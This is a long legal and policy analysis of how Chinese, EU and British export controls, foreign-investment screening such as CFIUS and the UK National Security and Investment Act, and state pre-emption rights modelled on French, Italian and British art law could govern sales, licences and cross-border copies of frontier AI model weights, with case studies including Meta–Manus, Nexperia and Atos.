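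China's export rules have no general exemption for transfers within a corporate group. Mondaq's guide concludes, based on dealings with officials, that the test is whether the technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese parent that sends technology to a foreign subsidiary is therefore exporting it. The same most likely applies when engineers in China provide technical services to a foreign affiliate, or when a parent lets the affiliate's staff look up and use its finished technology.

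The interim triggers clearly cover only some such transfers. A license agreement between parent and subsidiary falls under the second trigger. But if the parent copies the weights to its own server abroad, ownership and control do not change, and there may be no license. The registration form's question about exports without a contract suggests that MOFCOM expects exporters to report at least some of these copies, but the four triggers do not clearly require it.

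### After the comment period

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, 2026. MOFCOM had not announced a final catalogue by November 20, when Akin published its guide describing both the list of technologies and the scope of registration as unsettled. The duty to register continues until the revised catalogue takes effect.

The ministries were consulting on the previous revision, which covered battery technology, in January 2025 and published the result about six months later, on July 15. If this revision takes as long, the AI entries would take effect in about April 2027. They could come sooner, since MOFCOM says it consulted research institutes and major companies before publishing the draft. They could also take longer, since this revision would add 40 technologies and the 2025 revision added only one.

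### The Wassenaar Arrangement

China writes its export control catalogue alone, whereas European governments have traditionally taken most of their dual-use entries from international agreements, chiefly the 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Russia and nearly every EU country, but not China. The members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items, and each government then writes them into its own law and decides its own license applications.

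The members adopt changes by consensus, so a single government can block a new entry. This became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because many of the proposed controls were aimed partly at Russia. Several governments began to agree among themselves on the wording of new controls for quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and to adopt them under national law.

A Wassenaar entry for model weights would need Russia's agreement and would not bind China. Parallel national controls among allies are more realistic, though a buyer could turn to an ally that has not yet imposed them. Russia's ability to block adoption also weakens the American procedure under section 1758, because a control on weights could reach the three-year review without being adopted, however much support it had.

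### The EU Dual-Use Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 applies directly in all 27 member states, but national authorities issue the export licenses, which the regulation calls authorizations. Annex I lists dual-use items that need an authorization to leave the EU. Most of these items can move freely between member states.

The regulation defines export to include sending software or technology outside the EU electronically, or making it available electronically to people outside the EU. A laboratory in Paris would therefore be exporting its weights if it put them on a server and gave a company in Brazil the password to download them. The definition is less clear for hosted access.

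No entry in the 2025 edition of Annex I covers the weights of a general-purpose model. The Commission's update, in force since November 2025, added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, but nothing like the American ECCN 4E091. The list's controls on software and technology mostly depend on a connection with listed equipment, and a model is not specially designed for such equipment just because it can answer questions about it.

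The closest existing entry in Annex I is probably 4D004, which came from the Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defenses to extract data or change how other programs run. A model fine-tuned to write such programs could plausibly fall under this entry, but a general model that is good at hacking probably would not, because nobody specially designed it for that purpose. Annex I also excludes software and technology in the public domain, so openly published weights would not be controlled even if they matched an entry.

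The regulation has catch-all clauses for unlisted items. Under Article 4, a national authority can require an authorization by informing the exporter that an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorization. Article 5 has a similar rule for cyber-surveillance tools that a buyer might use for repression or serious human rights abuses, but it covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance.

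Article 4 works much like an American is-informed letter, but on narrower grounds. A French official could use it to stop delivery of weights to a missile program. Using it against the foreign company in the hypothetical sale would require some evidence of a prohibited use, and the power of the model alone would not be enough.

Article 9 allows a member state to impose national controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. France, where the developer Mistral AI is based, could use it to require a license for frontier weights without waiting for the other 26 members. Mistral might then try to copy its weights to Germany and export them from there. Article 10 partly prevents this. Once the Commission has published the French control, German authorities can, but do not have to, require an authorization for the same item by informing the exporter of a security concern.

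EU member states have used their national powers mainly to control hardware. The Netherlands has controlled advanced chipmaking machines since 2023 and widened those controls in 2024 and 2025, while Spain and France have listed quantum technology. In April 2025 the Commission recommended that governments consult each other before adopting national lists. Later that year it updated Annex I, the common EU list, to include several of these technologies, even though Wassenaar had not formally adopted controls on them. The same procedure could extend a control on model weights from one country's list to all 27 member states.

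### British strategic export controls

British controls are based on the Export Control Act 2002 and the Export Control Order 2008. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the earlier EU dual-use list, to which it adds national entries. Northern Ireland still follows the EU regulation. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, handles license applications.

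UK export controls cover software and technology transferred by email, download or other electronic means, as well as controlled technology read out over the telephone. Whether a transfer needs a license depends on where the technology goes, so a London laboratory needs one to send a controlled file to its own Paris office, just as it would to send the file to a customer there. A general license may cover both transfers.

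Like the European list, the British list includes 4D004 and has no entry for the weights of general-purpose models. In April 2024 the government added national controls on quantum computers, some semiconductor technology and advanced manufacturing equipment. The Export Control Act 2002 would let ministers add weights in the same way, because it allows controls on exports that could harm national security.

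Until they do, a restriction on weights would depend on end-use controls. An exporter of unlisted technology needs a license if it knows or has been told that the technology may help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and it must make reasonable inquiries if it has grounds for suspicion. A separate control covers military uses in embargoed countries. In 2022 the government extended this control to use by those countries' police and security services, and applied it to China.

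The treatment of China is one of the clearer differences between British and EU law. The EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and member states differ over whether it triggers the military clause in Article 4. If a laboratory planned to send its weights to a Chinese company with military customers, British officials would have a firmer basis for stopping it than officials in some EU countries.

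### One copy sent to a subsidiary

Suppose three laboratories, in Beijing, Paris and London, have each trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Each copies the weights to a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, which will run the model for customers in the region. None of the laboratories used sensitive training data, and no customer has military connections.

| Laboratory | Is the copy an export? | Duty at present | Duty if weights were listed |
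|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Yes, on officials' usual view | Register if the subsidiary receives a license; otherwise unclear | Obtain a license, possibly an automatic one |
| Paris | Yes | None, unless French authorities invoke a catch-all clause | Obtain an authorization or qualify for a general one |
| London | Yes | None, unless an end-use control applies | Obtain a license or qualify for a general one |

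Under the Chinese draft, MOFCOM would offer automatic licensing for a company's own cloud and for computing centers that it builds and operates itself. If the Singapore subsidiary rented servers from a local provider, the laboratory might have to go through the ordinary procedure. That procedure involves approving a contract, and a company copying a file to itself may not have one.

The EU already has a general authorization, EU007, for sending many kinds of listed software and technology to group companies in certain countries, including Singapore. If the Commission listed weights, it would have to decide whether EU007 should cover them. Covering them would let the Paris laboratory serve Asian customers without applying for an individual authorization, but the weights could then leave the EU with little scrutiny of the subsidiary's security.

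If the subsidiary were in Berlin, the Paris laboratory would not be exporting the weights, but the other two laboratories would. If it were in Shanghai, the Beijing laboratory would be moving the weights within China, and the European laboratories would have to consider the military end-use rules.

A year later, each group might sell its Singapore subsidiary to a foreign company, leaving the weights on the same servers. European controls, unlike American ones, do not generally follow an item after a lawful export, so the Paris and London laboratories would probably need no export license for the sale unless they had earlier accepted a condition requiring one. China's third trigger covers a change of control over technology in China, but this copy would already be in Singapore. The buyer would obtain a frontier model by buying shares, and a government that objected would have to use its powers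 over company sales.

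## Review of company and asset sales

Many governments can review foreign takeovers for national security risks and can block them or attach conditions. Lawmakers designed most of these powers for company takeovers, so they vary in how well they apply to a sale or license of model weights alone.

### Which deals the American committee can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of nine government departments and offices, chaired by the Treasury. It can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Since 2018 it has also covered some minority investments in companies with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these if the investor gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a say in important decisions.

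CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of assets only if the assets amount to a US business. The Treasury's regulations give the example of a foreign company buying a warehouse. CFIUS has no jurisdiction if the warehouse is empty, but it does if the buyer also takes over the staff, customer list, equipment and software used to run it, because the buyer has then acquired a business.

CFIUS could probably review the hypothetical $2 billion sale if the buyer acquired the laboratory's engineers, customers and training code along with the weights. If the buyer received only the weights and the laboratory carried on as before, the buyer would have a strong argument that it had not acquired a business, and a licensee would have an even stronger one.

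Congress considered closing this gap in an early version of the 2018 reform, which would have let CFIUS review arrangements, such as joint ventures, in which an American company supplied intellectual property and support to a foreign one. Technology companies objected, and Congress left such transfers to export controls, which it strengthened by passing ECRA in the same package. CFIUS therefore relies on BIS to control transfers that involve only technology, and BIS now has no entry for model weights on its control list.

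Congress expressly made sales in bankruptcy subject to CFIUS review, so a foreign buyer could not avoid it by acquiring a failed laboratory from its administrator. CFIUS can also review a deal that the parties structured to evade review.

### When the parties must file

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Parties file because CFIUS can review an unreported deal years after it closes, and clearance normally protects them from such a review.

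Filing is mandatory in two situations and must happen at least 30 days before closing. One is when a foreign government holds at least 49 percent of a buyer that is acquiring at least 25 percent of a company with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

The other filing requirement depends directly on export controls. The parties must file if the target company makes or develops a critical technology that would require a U.S. export authorization to send to the buyer or certain of its owners. Critical technologies include items on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls for certain reasons, such as regional stability, and technologies that it controls under section 1758 of ECRA. They do not include ordinary EAR99 items.

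BIS controlled model weights under 4E091 for regional stability reasons, so a laboratory with covered weights had a critical technology. Most export license exceptions do not affect whether a filing is required, so a Japanese buyer that could have received the weights without a license would still have had to report its purchase of the laboratory.

BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, so a laboratory's weights no longer make a CFIUS filing mandatory. CFIUS can still review a foreign takeover, but it may have to find the deal itself. It no longer has jurisdiction over non-controlling minority investments in a laboratory that has no other critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

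BIS could restore the filing duty by listing weights again, even temporarily. An is-informed letter would not normally restore the duty, because it adds nothing to the list. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic might have been an exception, since it cited section 1758.

### Suspension, conditions and forced sale

CFIUS weighs the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the business and the possible harm to national security. During the review, it can suspend a deal that has not closed or impose interim conditions. For an AI laboratory, such a condition might bar the buyer from accessing any weights until the review ends.

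If CFIUS finds a risk that it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement or imposes conditions. These might require the laboratory to keep its weights on American servers, limit access to vetted staff, appoint a government-approved security officer, and pay for outside audits. The conditions continue after the deal closes, so they can cover later copying of the weights to the buyer's home country, which would not itself be an acquisition.

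If conditions would not be enough, CFIUS refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The president must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and conclude that most other laws are inadequate to deal with the risk. He can then block the deal or order the buyer to sell what it has acquired.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up a chip business it had bought from Emcore in 2024. He did so even though the price was only about $3 million and HieFo had bought assets rather than shares.

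### Britain's power over assets

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers assets even when they are acquired without a business. These include land, movable property, and ideas, information or techniques that have economic value. The Act's examples include trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms and software. It does not mention model weights, but they would almost certainly qualify as information with economic value.

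Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. A license to run a copy of the weights gives the licensee such a right, even though ownership of the weights does not change. The acquirer does not have to be foreign, so ministers could also review a sale of weights between two London companies.

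Notification is mandatory only for certain purchases of shares or votes in companies in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. Such a purchase is void if the parties complete it without approval. A company that sells or licenses only its weights does not have to notify anyone, so ministers may first learn of the deal from the press.

Ministers can "call in" a deal for review before or after it happens. They have five years to call in a completed deal that needed no notification, but must act within six months of becoming aware of it. During the review, an interim order can stop the parties from completing the deal or sharing information. A final order can impose conditions, block the deal or require the parties to undo it. Companies that disobey risk fines of up to £10 million or 5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

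In November 2022 ministers ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, to sell at least 86 percent of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory. Nexperia had taken over the factory in July 2021, before the Act came into force.

### The Manchester license

The closest precedent for a license of weights is the first deal that ministers blocked under the Act. The University of Manchester planned to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision technology to the Chinese company Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. SCAMP sensors process images on the same chip that captures them. The license would have let the company develop, test, make and sell products based on the technology.

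On July 20, 2022, the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the deal. He said in his order that the technology had potential military as well as civilian uses, and that it could help build capabilities that might threaten national security. The university would have kept ownership of the technology, and no company was being sold. Kwarteng did not have to show that the technology was on an export control list.

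A license of frontier weights could pose a similar risk, so ministers could probably block one on the same reasoning. Timing would matter more, however, because a company that receives weights can run the model the same day, whereas Beijing Infinite Vision would have had to design and manufacture products before it could benefit fully from its license. If ministers called in the license a month after delivery, they could order the licensee to delete the weights, but a Chinese licensee with no British assets would have little reason to obey.

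### Meta's purchase of Manus

In 2026 Chinese officials reversed an American company's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based company that makes an AI agent for tasks such as market research, coding and data analysis. Manus's first product, released in March 2025, ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so the company's value lay mainly in its software, staff and customers.

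According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect founded Manus in 2022. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May 2025. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, where Butterfly Effect also reincorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says this let the company bypass American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms.

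Accounts differ on how complete the move was. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, says that development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company. If so, the deal resembled an ordinary foreign purchase of a Chinese technology business. If the teams had left, Beijing was claiming authority over technology because it was originally developed in China. IBTimes UK also reports this broader claim, saying that Chinese law treats technology developed in China by Chinese teams as a domestic asset, wherever the holding company is registered.

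Meta announced its purchase of the AI startup Manus in late December 2025, for more than $2 billion. In January, China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), began reviewing the deal with the commerce ministry and the antitrust regulator. They investigated whether it had broken export control and technology transfer laws, according to *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026). Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

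In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. On April 27 the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the deal, which had already closed. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that, because a completed deal is hard to unwind, the order was mainly a warning about similar deals and a source of leverage before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump.

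Meta complied. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On August 11 Manus announced that it would become independent again, in a blog post quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

China's leverage over the founders and Meta probably mattered more than its legal argument. It could not seize a Singapore company's shares or search Meta's servers, but it could keep the founders in the country. Meta also earns a substantial part of its advertising revenue from Chinese companies. A state without such leverage would have found it much harder to reverse the deal.

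### What a reversal can recover

Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its own products. The table shows what an order can achieve after that kind of integration. Manus apparently had no frontier weights to hand over, so the last row covers a laboratory that has them.

| What has moved | What an order can achieve | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Return to former investors or sale to a new owner | Disputes over price |
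| Staff | Return to the separated company | What each side has learned |
| Code | Removal from products and deletion | Hidden copies and rewritten versions |
| User data | Deletion | Copies that users or partners have saved |
| Weights | Deletion of known copies | Any missed copy, which works as well as the original |

Manus said it would delete data that users had generated after December 29, 2025, to comply with regulators, and would tell affected users to make backups. The public can see deletion on that scale, but outsiders could not easily check whether Meta had kept a copy of the code.

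For model weights, the threat of reversing a sale may be more useful than the reversal itself, because a buyer that expects to lose a $2 billion purchase is less likely to attempt it. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". ChinaTalk concludes that, under China's new export rules, a company could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its legal home.

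### The revised EU regulation

In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block foreign investments. The 2019 screening regulation made them share information with each other and the Commission, but did not require them to have a screening system. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that requires every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive areas, including AI. The new rules also cover purchases by EU companies that foreign investors control, so a Chinese group could not avoid screening by buying a French laboratory through a German subsidiary. Governments have 18 months after the regulation enters into force to apply it.

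The revised regulation still concerns investments in companies, which would generally not include a foreign company's purchase of one copy of a laboratory's weights. National laws often have similar limits. The Dutch screening law, for example, requires companies in sensitive technologies to report a change of control or the acquisition of significant influence, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The firm expected the government to add certain AI technologies to the law soon.

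### Transfers without a buyer

A laboratory can also send its weights abroad without selling anything. The table shows how the American, British and EU systems would most likely treat the main routes.

| Route | CFIUS | UK Act | Revised EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the laboratory to a foreign buyer | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sale of the weights alone | Probably not covered | Covered | Generally not covered |
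| License of the weights | Normally not covered | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Copy to a foreign subsidiary | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |
| Copy to the laboratory's own server abroad | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The British Act may cover copying weights to a subsidiary, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person and gains a right to use them. It would not cover copying them within a single company, because nobody acquires anything.

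If an American laboratory copied model weights to a Singapore subsidiary and later sold the subsidiary, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) would have no jurisdiction over the sale unless the subsidiary also did business in the United States or the parties had planned both steps to evade review. To stop the laboratory from copying the weights to the subsidiary, a government needs an export control or a power over the laboratory's decisions.

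### The Dutch order at Nexperia

The Dutch government used a power of this second kind in 2025 against Nexperia, which makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than CNY 30 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, the minister, Vincent Karremans, said he had serious indications of wrongdoing by Nexperia's chief executive. The letter alleged that the chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property rights to a foreign company he owned.

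On September 30, 2025, Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year, and the minister could block or reverse decisions that threatened the company's future in Europe. Normal production continued, and the state did not buy anything or take any shares.

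The legal basis was thin. The Act lets ministers issue orders to keep goods available for emergencies, but Taylor Wessing notes that it does not explain the powers Karremans claimed or set criteria for using them. In *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (Karremans, 2025), the minister told parliament that he had considered other measures and found this the only suitable and proportionate one. He explained that the order relied on the Dutch head office's authority over its subsidiaries, which made the board's cooperation very important.

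A separate court case made that cooperation more likely. Members of Nexperia's management had complained to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run. On October 1 the chamber suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech. It then appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

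China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, after seven weeks, citing steps by China to restore supplies. He left the order available for later use because the court was protecting the company's interests, which might differ from the public interest.

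The court's measures lasted longer. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, says that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares and has temporarily lost only its majority vote. The ruling did not decide whether the minister was right to intervene.

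Wingtech took the dispute to a court in Dongguan, China, in May 2026, seeking CNY 8 billion and the return of its control of Nexperia. In August the court froze about CNY 2.1 billion of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

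On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials now running Nexperia say that its Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated from the group and that Wingtech controls them.

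An order like Karremans's could forbid a laboratory to copy its weights to a subsidiary or to its own server abroad, even if no acquisition or foreign buyer were involved. But the Dutch Act is poorly suited to this, because it exists to keep goods available and a laboratory that sends a copy abroad still has the original at home. A minister could more easily justify stopping a sale that required the laboratory to delete its own copies.

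A government order would also have to come before the weights are copied to a foreign subsidiary. Nexperia's Chinese arm complained that it could not work normally after the Dutch head office interrupted its supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories make chips. But a subsidiary that already has the weights needs only computers to run the model, so its head office would have little left to withhold.

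## State rights to buy or take the weights

A state can forbid a laboratory to copy its weights abroad, but to obtain the weights itself, it must buy or take them. The most detailed rules for buying property that may soon leave the country concern art. France and Italy can take a buyer's place in a sale, while Britain delays the export license so that a domestic buyer can make an offer. A state right to buy weights would need the same elements: a duty to notify, a standstill, a price, a decision period, and terms for payment and delivery.

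### Replacing the winning bidder in France

In France, the state can take the place of the winning bidder at an auction of cultural goods. Under the Ministère de la Culture's *Ordonnance no 2017-1134 du 5 juillet 2017* (2017), the auction house must notify the government at least 15 days before the sale, which it can do by sending a catalogue for that purpose. When bidding ends, an official declares that the state may use its right. The state then has 15 days to confirm that it will buy the work at the winning price. Some private sales arranged by auction houses are also covered. The house must report these without delay, and the state's 15 days to confirm run from that report.

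The Ministère de la Culture's *Procédure pour une préemption* (2025) tells museums how to avoid influencing the price the state will pay. A museum sends its request to the ministry at least eight days before the auction. Its representative attends but stays silent until the auctioneer has declared the lot sold, which keeps the museum's budget secret. The museum must pay in full and may not use the 15 days to raise the money.

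French museums routinely use the right of pre-emption. The Art Newspaper's *Préemptions en cascade pour la vente L'Œil de Talabardon & Gautier* (2023) reports 14 pre-emptions at a single two-part sale in Paris. Sellers have little reason to object, since they receive the same price from a different buyer. The state risks paying an inflated price, because speculation can push up the bid it has to match, as Abadie (2017) noted in the parliamentary question *Exercice du droit de préemption sur les enchères publiques de trésors nationaux*.

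A private sale of weights would protect the state less against inflated prices than open bidding does, because the state would see only one negotiated price. The French rules do offer a model for bankruptcies, since a separate provision lets the state pre-empt the archives of a company in liquidation.

### Notice and standstill in Italy

Italy's rules are closer to what a state would need for weights, because they apply to private deals and prohibit delivery while the state decides. The 2004 heritage code, described in Leone's *Le alienazioni di beni culturali* (2012), requires anyone who transfers ownership of protected cultural property to notify the culture ministry within 30 days. The notice must identify the parties, the object, its location and the terms of the deal, and an incomplete notice counts as no notice.

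The ministry then has 60 days to buy the object at the contract price. During that time the sale is conditional and the seller may not hand the object over. If the ministry decides to buy, ownership passes to the state once the seller and the buyer have both been notified. A sale that breaks these rules is void. If the object has disappeared or left the country as a result, the person responsible owes the state the object's value.

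The duty to notify is wider than the right to buy because, for movable objects, it also covers transfers of possession without ownership. The ministry can buy only when the owner sells the object or contributes it to a company. If the same rules applied to weights, the state would learn of every license but could buy the weights only when their ownership was being transferred. In a forced or bankruptcy sale, the buyer must give the notice.

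The publicity in the Italian procedure would suit weights badly. The ministry informs regional and local authorities, which have 20 days to propose buying the object themselves, and for movable objects the region publishes a description and the price. This helps to find a museum that can afford the object. With a frontier model, thieves and foreign intelligence services would learn what was for sale, so the notice would have to be confidential and the state would have to be the buyer.

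### Beyeler v. Italy

Italy's earlier 1939 law gave the ministry two months to act but left the deadline unclear when a notice was incomplete. That gap led to *Beyeler v. Italy*, the leading European case on pre-emption, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in January 2000.

In 1977 the Swiss art dealer Ernst Beyeler bought Van Gogh's *Portrait of a Young Peasant* from a collector in Rome for 600 million lire, using an Italian antiques dealer as an intermediary. The collector notified the ministry of the sale but named only the intermediary, and the ministry did not use its right of pre-emption. A few months later, it refused permission to export the painting.

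In 1983 Beyeler told the ministry that he was the real buyer. Officials made no decision on pre-emption for almost five years. In May 1988 he agreed to sell the painting to the Peggy Guggenheim Collection in Venice for $8.5 million. That November the ministry pre-empted the 1977 sale, saying the original notice had not named him. It paid the 1977 price of 600 million lire, by then worth about $460,000, roughly 5 percent of the museum's offer.

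The Italian courts upheld the purchase, but the European Court held by 16 votes to one that Italy had violated Beyeler's right to the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions. It accepted that a state may control the art market to protect its heritage, and that Beyeler had not been open about his role before 1983. However, the ministry had known the truth since 1983 and gave no convincing reason for waiting to buy. The uncertainty in the law kept Beyeler's position precarious and let the state buy the painting far below its market value, which the court called an unjust enrichment. In 2002 it awarded him about €1.3 million, and Italy kept the painting.

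The judgment leaves states free to pre-empt, but they have to act promptly and consistently once they know the facts. The law also has to make clear to owners when the state's right ends, including after a defective notice. Italy's 2004 code gives the ministry 180 days from the date it receives a late notice or otherwise learns the missing details. Under that rule, the ministry would have had to decide on the Van Gogh by mid-1984.

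The Van Gogh became more valuable between 1977 and 1988, but a frontier model usually loses value as better ones appear. A state that pre-empted a two-year-old sale of weights at the original price would therefore probably pay too much, and the buyer would already have copied the file.

### Britain's export deferral

Britain uses export licensing to give domestic buyers time to buy important art, though it has no right to pre-empt sales. Arts Council England's *Guidance for exporters* (2021) explains the process. When an owner applies to export an important item, an expert adviser can object and refer the case to a committee of eight members, usually joined by three specialists. If the committee finds that the item is a national treasure, it recommends a fair market price, and the minister defers the license decision, usually for two to four months.

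If a museum or other suitable buyer expresses serious interest in that time, the owner has 15 business days to decide whether to grant it an option to buy. The option is a standard contract that the owner cannot renegotiate. It normally gives the buyer up to six months to raise the money, and the sale must close five to ten business days after the buyer exercises it. If the owner declines to grant the option, they keep the object, but the minister refuses the export license.

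The binding option dates from January 2021. Until then, an owner could promise to accept a matching offer and later withdraw. According to the Institute of Art and Law (2019), the government considered binding offers in 2003 and 2004 but rejected them after taking legal advice, because they would interfere too much with exporters' contractual and property rights.

A failed attempt to buy a Pontormo painting helped persuade the UK government to adopt binding offers. According to RICS Property Journal, the National Gallery raised £30.6 million to match the price of *Portrait of a Young Man in a Red Cap*, but the owner turned the offer down. The government refused the export license, so the painting stayed in Britain but in private hands. The change in policy followed an independent review and a consultation in which 28 of 42 respondents supported binding offers. The culture ministry's *Strengthening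 the Process for Retaining National Treasures* (DCMS, 2020) argues that the option is proportionate partly because no owner has to grant one.

The ministry considered binding only owners who had previously backed out of a sale. It decided against this because it could not reliably identify them, and an owner might apply under another name or through another company. A laboratory could use a new subsidiary in the same way, so a state's right over weights should apply to the file whoever holds it, regardless of the seller's record.

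Britain's export deferrals for cultural objects show that a delay achieves little without money. According to DCMS's *Export of Objects of Cultural Interest 2024-25* (2025), ministers deferred licenses for 18 objects worth £40.0 million that year. By the time the report went to press, British buyers had acquired six of them, including Alan Turing's working papers on a wartime speech-encryption project, for a total of £586,132, or 1.5 percent of the value of all 18. Three were still under deferral, and nine could leave the country. A seventeenth-century glass table top priced at £7.5 million attracted no offer in four months.

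The process also takes longer for expensive objects. In August 2026 ministers deferred a decision on a Rembrandt portrait priced at £71.7 million. The first deferral period ends on December 26, and any option would then run for nine months, according to the UK government's *Minister acts to help save Rembrandt masterpiece from leaving the UK*. The process could last until October 2027, by which time a frontier model would probably have several successors.

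| | France | Italy | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right | An auction or certain private sales | A sale of protected property | An application to export |
| Time to decide | 15 days | 60 days, or 180 after a late or defective notice | Usually 2–4 months, then up to 6 more to raise the money |
| Price | The winning bid | The contract price | A fair market price |
| Can the owner keep the object? | No, once it is sold | No, once it is sold | Yes, but without an export license |

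All three systems assume that there is one original. British officials have come closest to the problem of copying when dealing with manuscripts. In April 2025 an advisory group discussed whether keeping a copy in Britain could satisfy the national interest when the original left, and planned to recommend that ministers decide this in every case. Keeping a copy of a model's weights would give the state the model but would not deny it to the buyer.

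### Golden shares and the Atos case

Governments have also negotiated rights over technology companies in advance. One tool is a golden share, which gives its holder special powers, such as a veto over certain sales, however small the stake. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm took a 1 percent stake and one of three board seats in a main subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. EU law limits golden shares that deter investors from other member states.

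France combined a golden share with a purchase option in the case of Atos, an IT company whose subsidiary Bull makes supercomputers, including those that simulate French nuclear weapons. By early 2024 Atos had nearly €5 billion of debt, and its creditors or a foreign buyer might have gained control of sensitive businesses. In April the government sent a non-binding letter of intent to buy three of them (supercomputers, systems for military and other critical uses, and cybersecurity products) for €700 million to €1 billion.

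In June 2024 the French state lent Atos €50 million. In return it received a special share in Bull, which carried governance rights, and a right to acquire the sensitive businesses if an outside investor crossed 10 percent of the shares or votes in Atos or Bull. These protections kept the businesses within Atos while the company and the state argued about the price.

The first offer lapsed in October 2024 without a deal. In November the state offered €500 million for the supercomputer business alone, or up to €625 million if it performed well. By June 2025, after the two sides had left a video-analysis unit out of the sale, the offer was €410 million, of which €110 million depended on results. They signed in July 2025 and planned to complete the deal in the first half of 2026.

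France negotiated this purchase without having to use its option. It took 15 months from the first letter to a signed contract, which was acceptable because a supercomputer factory cannot be copied overnight. The terms also depended on Atos's financial weakness. A profitable AI laboratory would have no reason to give a government such rights for a €50 million loan, though it might in exchange for electricity, land or a large defense contract.

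The United States obtained a similar right at the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government received a stake of about 10 percent and a warrant to buy roughly 5 percent more at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, so the warrant mainly discourages that sale. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories. A minority stake would not entitle the government to a copy of the weights or let it stop a transfer unless the shares carried those rights.

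### Taking weights without the owner's consent

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. American courts treat trade secrets as property, so the government could in principle take weights this way. But federal officials need a statute that authorizes the taking, and the general federal statutes concern land, so Congress would probably have to pass a new one for weights.

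An owner may move property out of a state before a law allowing its seizure takes effect. In March 1984, Maryland was about to let the city of Baltimore take the Colts, a football team, by eminent domain. The owner trucked the team's equipment to Indianapolis overnight, before the law took effect. A federal court later held that Baltimore could not take the team because it had already left the state.

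The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the government requisition property, but those powers lapsed in 1953. Its remaining powers include making companies accept government orders and fill them first, and allocating materials, services and facilities to national defense. The Cairo Review notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Act to require AI developers to report safety-test results.

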